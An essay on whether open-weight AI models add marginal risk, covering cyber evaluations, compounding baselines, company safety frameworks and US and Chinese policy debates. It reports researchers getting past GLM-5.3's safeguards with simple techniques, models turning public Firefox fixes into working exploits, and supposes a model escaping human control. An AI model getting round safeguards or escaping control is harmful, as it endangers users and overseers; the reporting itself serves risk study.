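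The best open model may be more useful to an attacker than a stronger closed one, because ordinary customers get closed models with system-level safeguards on. The British and American testers switched those safeguards off to measure the models' full ability. The best open model may also be cheaper. AISI estimated that a long run of the network attack cost $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with another open model, DeepSeek V4-Pro, compared with about $85 for the closed models it matched them against.

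So far defenders have kept better access to the strongest tools, as the paper assumed, but this is because a developer restricted access to its model, which doesn't favour open release. In April 2026 Anthropic gave selected defenders Claude Mythos Preview, a closed model that could build complete attacks by itself. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) reports that these defenders used it to find more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software. In August Z.ai released GLM-5.3, which has strong abilities of the same kind and which anyone can download. Fasano and colleagues got past its safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time with simple techniques that failed against Anthropic's safeguarded models. They work for a competitor of Z.ai, so independent tests are more persuasive.

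*AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits* (Ament, Edelman and Barry, 2026), one such test from Epoch AI, studied the time between a software maker publishing a fix and users receiving it. GLM-5.3 used fixes that Mozilla had published to develop attacks on six successive releases of the Firefox browser, at a computing cost of about $1,000 each. A user only had to visit a malicious page for the attacker to read files on the computer. No provider's safeguards interrupted the work.

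The $1,000 excludes more than $100,000 that the researchers spent on setup and experiments, and they spent a similar amount on Google's Chrome without success. The attacks on the latest versions had needed a further flaw, which the researchers reported to Mozilla and Mozilla fixed. Ament and colleagues do not say whether open models favour attackers or defenders overall, but their result exposes a weakness in the reasoning of 2024. A defender with the better model may find the flaw first and still put users at risk by publishing the fix before users have it.

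Nathan Lambert, who writes about open models, thinks people have exaggerated the danger. In *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?* (Lambert, 2026), he revisits his earlier argument that there was little public evidence of much change more than a month after GLM-5.3 came out. He had also written that even a leak of Mythos itself would have made attacks rise faster but not caused a new kind of catastrophe. A run of critical vulnerability disclosures in October 2026 made him nervous, though he largely stood by his view. He points out that finding a flaw is only one stage of an attack, and that someone still has to get victims to a malicious page.

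The surge in disclosures doesn't settle the dispute, because defenders using closed models were also finding and reporting many flaws. To estimate what open models added, investigators would need to know which tools attackers used in actual break-ins.

The low rating from 2024, however, no longer describes what open models can do. It concerned finding flaws, and GLM-5.3 can also turn them into working attacks. The strongest closed models have also improved. Kovacs (2026) reports in *UK's Hardest AI Hacking Test Doesn't Survive Its First Round* that OpenAI's GPT-6 and GPT-6.2 Astra beat the most difficult simulated network AISI had built. If the recent gap between open and closed models persists, defenders have until about mid-2027 before anyone can download a comparable model.

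## Is added risk the right measure, and what policy follows from it?

Comparing a new model with what people can already use makes sense, at least for a single release. But each release adds to what people can already use, so the next developer's model is compared with a higher baseline.

Suppose AI scams claim 100 victims a year, and a developer releases a model that raises the number by 5%. The next developer measures its model against that new level, finds that it would add another 5%, and releases it too. After ten such releases, the increases compound to about 163 victims a year, a rise of 63%, although no single release added more than 5%. If the developers had all measured from the original 100 victims and agreed to stop at an increase of 20%, they would have stopped before the fourth release, which brings the total to about 122.

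The size of the starting risk also matters. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) points out that a 5% rise in deaths from heart attacks is far worse than a 5% rise in deaths from shark attacks, so a limit on added risk should be a number of deaths, not a percentage.

*Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting*, a 2025 workshop paper, names the two ways of measuring added risk. A pre-AI baseline is a world without modern AI systems, such as one with only 2023 technology. A post-AI baseline includes the most dangerous models already available. In the invented example, the tenth release adds 5% to the risk on a post-AI baseline, while on a pre-AI baseline the risk has risen by the whole 63%. The paper found that AI developers were inconsistent about which baseline they meant and recommended that they make it clear.

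OpenAI's study of gpt-oss relied heavily on a post-AI baseline, comparing the model with open models that anyone could already download. Wallace and colleagues warned that, with this kind of comparison, a series of open releases could gradually reach high or critical levels of capability without any single release standing out. They also checked gpt-oss against an absolute limit, OpenAI's own threshold for "High" capability, and it was below that threshold, so both tests led to the same conclusion. But they thought even small open models might reach the threshold if progress continued at a similar pace. A developer could then have a model that was over the limit but added little to what people already had.

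### Companies that compare themselves with competitors

Some companies have written down what they might do in a similar situation. *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* (Williams, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025) looks at safety frameworks, the documents in which developers state which dangerous abilities they test for and what safeguards they will apply. Of the thirteen organisations that had published one by October 2025, at least six referred, explicitly or implicitly, to risk relative to competitors' models: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and Amazon.

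The six differ a good deal. Amazon mentioned only help beyond "other publicly available research or existing tools", which may or may not include rival models. OpenAI explicitly said that if another developer released a highly capable model without comparable safeguards, it could lower its own, as long as this did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It would have to announce the change and stay more protective than the other developer. Anthropic reasoned that in such a case its own contribution to the risk would be small, and promised to press the US government to regulate.

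Consider a terrorist who wants help with a biological weapon when one company already offers a capable model with weak safeguards. A second company can lower its safeguards to match without raising the total risk only if three things hold:

- The terrorist knows about the first model.
- Switching to it is easy.
- Using both models together gives no extra help.

Williams and colleagues think the first two are questionable and the third is unlikely. The terrorist may know only the more famous model, or may find an open model too difficult to run. Two models with different strengths can also be more useful together than either alone.

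Other kinds of harm are even less likely to stay constant. If one company's chatbot gives dangerous health advice, more people get such advice when a second company's chatbot starts giving it too. If one model has a 1% chance of escaping human control, adding a second model with an independent 1% chance raises the chance that at least one escapes to 1.99%.

A company also has to establish that its rival's model is as capable and less protected, which is hard when developers keep some of their safeguards secret. Anthropic could not even be sure whether its own Claude Opus 4 had passed the threshold for stricter protection, and applied the protection anyway. A company that misjudges a rival may lower its safeguards without good reason, and others may then follow. OpenAI's promise to stay more protective than its rival would limit how far it lowers its safeguards, but the least careful company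 would still largely set the standard.

### The moral objection

Critics also object to the reasoning behind added risk. A virus laboratory whose poor security gave it a 1% chance each month of starting a pandemic would not become acceptable just because another laboratory was equally careless. Williams and colleagues similarly find it hard to imagine an aviation company persuading a regulator to relax safety measures because a competitor had killed more passengers.

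They also give an example from liability law. A worker spends time at five asbestos mines, and exposure at any two is enough to cause a fatal cancer. Each mine's owner can truthfully say that the worker would have fallen ill even without that mine. Added risk is therefore zero for every owner, although together they caused the death. Some courts hold all of them liable.

The same thing can happen with less extreme numbers. Suppose three developers each have an independent 50% chance of causing the same catastrophe. The chance that at least one does is 87.5%. If one developer stops, the chance falls to 75%, so each can say it adds only 12.5 percentage points. Their contributions sum to 37.5 points, less than half of the risk they create together. When the risks are very small, the contributions add up to almost exactly the total, so the problem is easy to miss in ordinary cases.

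Added risk seems limited as a measure because it covers only the difference one developer's choice makes if everyone else's choices stay the same. It doesn't show whether developers as a group should all stop, and it doesn't account for agreements they could make with each other.

### What can be said for added risk

Absolute risk is very hard to measure because catastrophes are rare and depend on circumstances, and there is little evidence for estimating their probability. Researchers can still test whether people do better with a model than with the internet alone, even if they have no idea whether the yearly chance of an AI-assisted pandemic is one in a thousand or one in a million. Williams and colleagues accept this and call added risk a generally sensible measure, but they object to using competitors as the baseline.

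A fixed baseline would prevent the drift while keeping the comparison. But researchers will find it harder each year to work out what people could have done with 2023 technology, and somebody still has to decide how large an increase in risk is too much. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) contrasts AI with older safety-critical industries, most of which check whether the risk that remains after safeguards is within set limits, using a stable baseline.

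In the 2024 paper, Kapoor and colleagues also asked a different question from the one in the company frameworks, namely what changes when a developer publishes a model's weights instead of keeping them private. They did not suggest that a company could weaken its safeguards because a rival had done so. But they let the analyst choose the baseline, so their method does not prevent the baseline from drifting either. Comparing the open and closed versions of one model also cannot show whether either is safe enough to release.

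Added risk is probably the right measure for choosing between kinds of release, and for deciding whether a rule aimed at open models would achieve anything. But it should be used with an absolute limit on risk, even a rough one. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* argues that added risk is usually preferable for dangers that AI makes worse, such as cyberattacks, and total risk for dangers that AI creates, such as AI systems acting against human control.

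### What the 2024 paper recommended

Kapoor and colleagues asked governments to fund research into the risks of open models and to keep it independent of the companies that build them. If that research showed a significant added risk, governments could consider further steps, such as strengthening the systems that attackers target. Developers of open models should say which safety measures they have taken and which they are leaving to the firms that build on their work. Otherwise, each may assume the other has dealt with a problem. Competition regulators should check whether the promised economic benefits are real.

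Kapoor and his co-authors were wary of rules written with closed models in mind. Developers of open models have little control over how others use them, so they would struggle to comply with a law that made them liable for that use, or with a strict requirement to watermark everything a model produces. The researchers wanted governments to justify such burdens before imposing them.

That puts the burden of proof on those who want restrictions. This is a reasonable default for most software, because a government that waits too long can still order a recall, but nobody can recall open weights once they are released.

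### The American government's first answer

The US Commerce Department's National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA) wrote the report on open models that the 2023 executive order had called for. It asked for public comments in February 2024 and published its conclusions on 30 July. According to the law firm Akin Gump's summary, *NTIA Releases Report on Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights* (2024), NTIA used a "marginal risk analysis", which considered the risks specific to open weights and left aside those of AI in general.

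NTIA's *Policy Approaches and Recommendations* lists three options. The government could restrict the weights of powerful models, monitor the field and prepare to respond, or accept or promote openness. NTIA chose monitoring and advised against restrictions. It wanted the government to collect evidence, evaluate it, and act on it if necessary, possibly by limiting access to future models.

NTIA's *Open Model Weights Report* acknowledged that it offered little insight into future releases. Nextgov's *NTIA advocates open AI model weights in report to White House* (2024) quotes the agency's view that measuring marginal risks and benefits would be "extremely difficult" even for someone who could predict perfectly how models would perform. NTIA's advice therefore depended on the government doing the monitoring early enough to act before a dangerous release.

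### The dispute over Chinese models

Two years later, the argument was as much about China as about openness. In July 2026 the Beijing company Moonshot AI released Kimi K3, an open model that rivalled the best American ones. Forlini (2026) reported in *Top AI companies say they want Chinese models to stay available* that the Trump administration was considering banning Chinese open models to prevent a crippling cyberattack and protect America's lead.

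Some of the complaints had little to do with open weights. Truth on the Market's *Open Models, Closed Minds* (2026) reports Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent's warning that "open source is not open season on American IP", and treats the case against Chinese models as largely a trade argument. The International Center for Law & Economics, which also published the article, adds that the government was complaining about fraudulent access to American services and chip smuggling. Both could have benefited a closed Chinese model too.

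American companies opposed a ban in *Open Weights and American AI Leadership*, a letter dated 24 July 2026. Microsoft posted it with the names of more than 200 organisations, including Nvidia, Meta, Google and OpenAI. The signatories admitted that developers lose control of released weights, but argued that defenders need models as good as the attackers' and that many outside researchers can find flaws a single company would miss. They asked for protections "tied to real and demonstrated harms".

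Anthropic did not sign. Three days later, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in a company statement that Anthropic had never advocated a ban on open models. He argued that stopping American businesses from using Chinese models would do nothing about misuse, because legitimate businesses do not plan attacks. This is the logic of added risk applied to a policy, and it seems right, because anyone who wanted the weights for a crime could still download them.

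Amodei wanted tighter controls on chips, action against companies that use the outputs of American models to train their own on an industrial scale, and mandatory safety tests for all sufficiently capable models, open or closed. He disagreed with the letter's view that wide access helps defenders more than attackers. He feared that a capable model could help someone make a pandemic virus quickly, while a defence would take years.

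Nearly everyone in the dispute had money at stake, so the arguments have to be judged on their merits. Forlini notes that Nvidia sells the chips that open models run on, and that companies such as Replit, which build products on other firms' models, want cheaper models. Anthropic competes with the Chinese developers, and controls on their chips would help it whatever its motives.

### A Chinese framework for open models

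One of the more detailed proposals came from a Chinese developer of open models. Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, set out rules that the safety organisation Concordia AI wrote with Z.ai, the company behind GLM-5.3. They scale precautions to a model's position relative to the best closed models:

| Open model's capability | Precautions |
|---|---|
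| Above the best closed models | The most intensive testing before release, an outside audit and continuous monitoring afterwards |
| Level with them | Standard tests and shared safety guidance |
| Well below them | Simplified tests and self-regulation by developers and the community |

This spares small developers with weak models most of the burden. But the best closed models keep improving, so a model of fixed ability moves down the table without becoming less dangerous. This is the same drift as in the example of the ten releases.

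Tse and colleagues recognise that small increases in risk can compound, so they also include absolute limits. They say developers should suspend the release of any model that crosses a "red line", such as those for biological threats or cyberattacks. Developers should test what a skilled attacker could make the model do by training it further, and set the limits lower than for a closed model because they cannot count on safeguards surviving. For borderline models, developers can give vetted researchers access first or offer a hosted service while deciding whether to release the weights.

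Z.ai followed a version of this with GLM-5.3, which it gave to selected security partners before publishing the weights. That gave some defenders a head start, but outside researchers still got past the model's safeguards. The framework is also voluntary and leaves developers to judge their own products.

### Where Kapoor stands now

Kapoor has since developed a broader position with Arvind Narayanan, a Princeton computer scientist who also co-wrote the 2024 paper. Their April 2025 essay, "AI as Normal Technology", classed AI with electricity and the internet and argued that its economic effects would arrive slowly, because people and organisations take time to adopt new tools. The journalist Derek Thompson accepted much of this in *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate* (2026), but thought the dangers of AI justified extraordinary government action.

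Kapoor and Narayanan replied in May 2026 with the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* They concede that their argument about slow adoption does not cover misuse, since an attacker has no organisation to reform before causing harm. There they rely on resilience, making society better able to withstand and recover from attacks, whatever tools the attackers use.

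Kapoor and Narayanan argue against restricting models by contrasting AI with nuclear weapons. Governments could limit the spread of nuclear weapons because a bomb needs enriched uranium, which is hard to obtain. AI has no equivalent bottleneck, and they put the gap between the best models and the publicly available ones at a few months at most. A government serious about limiting the spread of AI would have to restrict open models and even paid access to closed ones, then tighten the rules again as models improved. Kapoor and Narayanan also recall that the US government once tried to restrict encryption software, which later became the basis of online banking and shopping.

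They do not oppose every measure. They call export controls on chips a modest intervention and say that voluntary tests before release could give defenders time to prepare. In the meantime, they want governments to pay for security testing in schools, hospitals and power grids, and to improve screening of synthetic DNA orders.

This position is stronger than the one in the 2024 paper because it does not depend on the added risk being small. If dangerous abilities will spread anyway, better defences are worth having whether open models add a little risk or a lot. But a few months' delay can be valuable, as it was for the defenders who had early access to Anthropic's Mythos, and a steady lag would give defenders a similar head start with each new generation of models. In biology, if Amodei is right about how long defences take, a few months would not be enough, and governments would have to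 build the defences well before the models arrive. Kapoor and Narayanan admit that the US government has done little of this work so far, and that restricting a handful of companies is easier than getting many agencies to cooperate.
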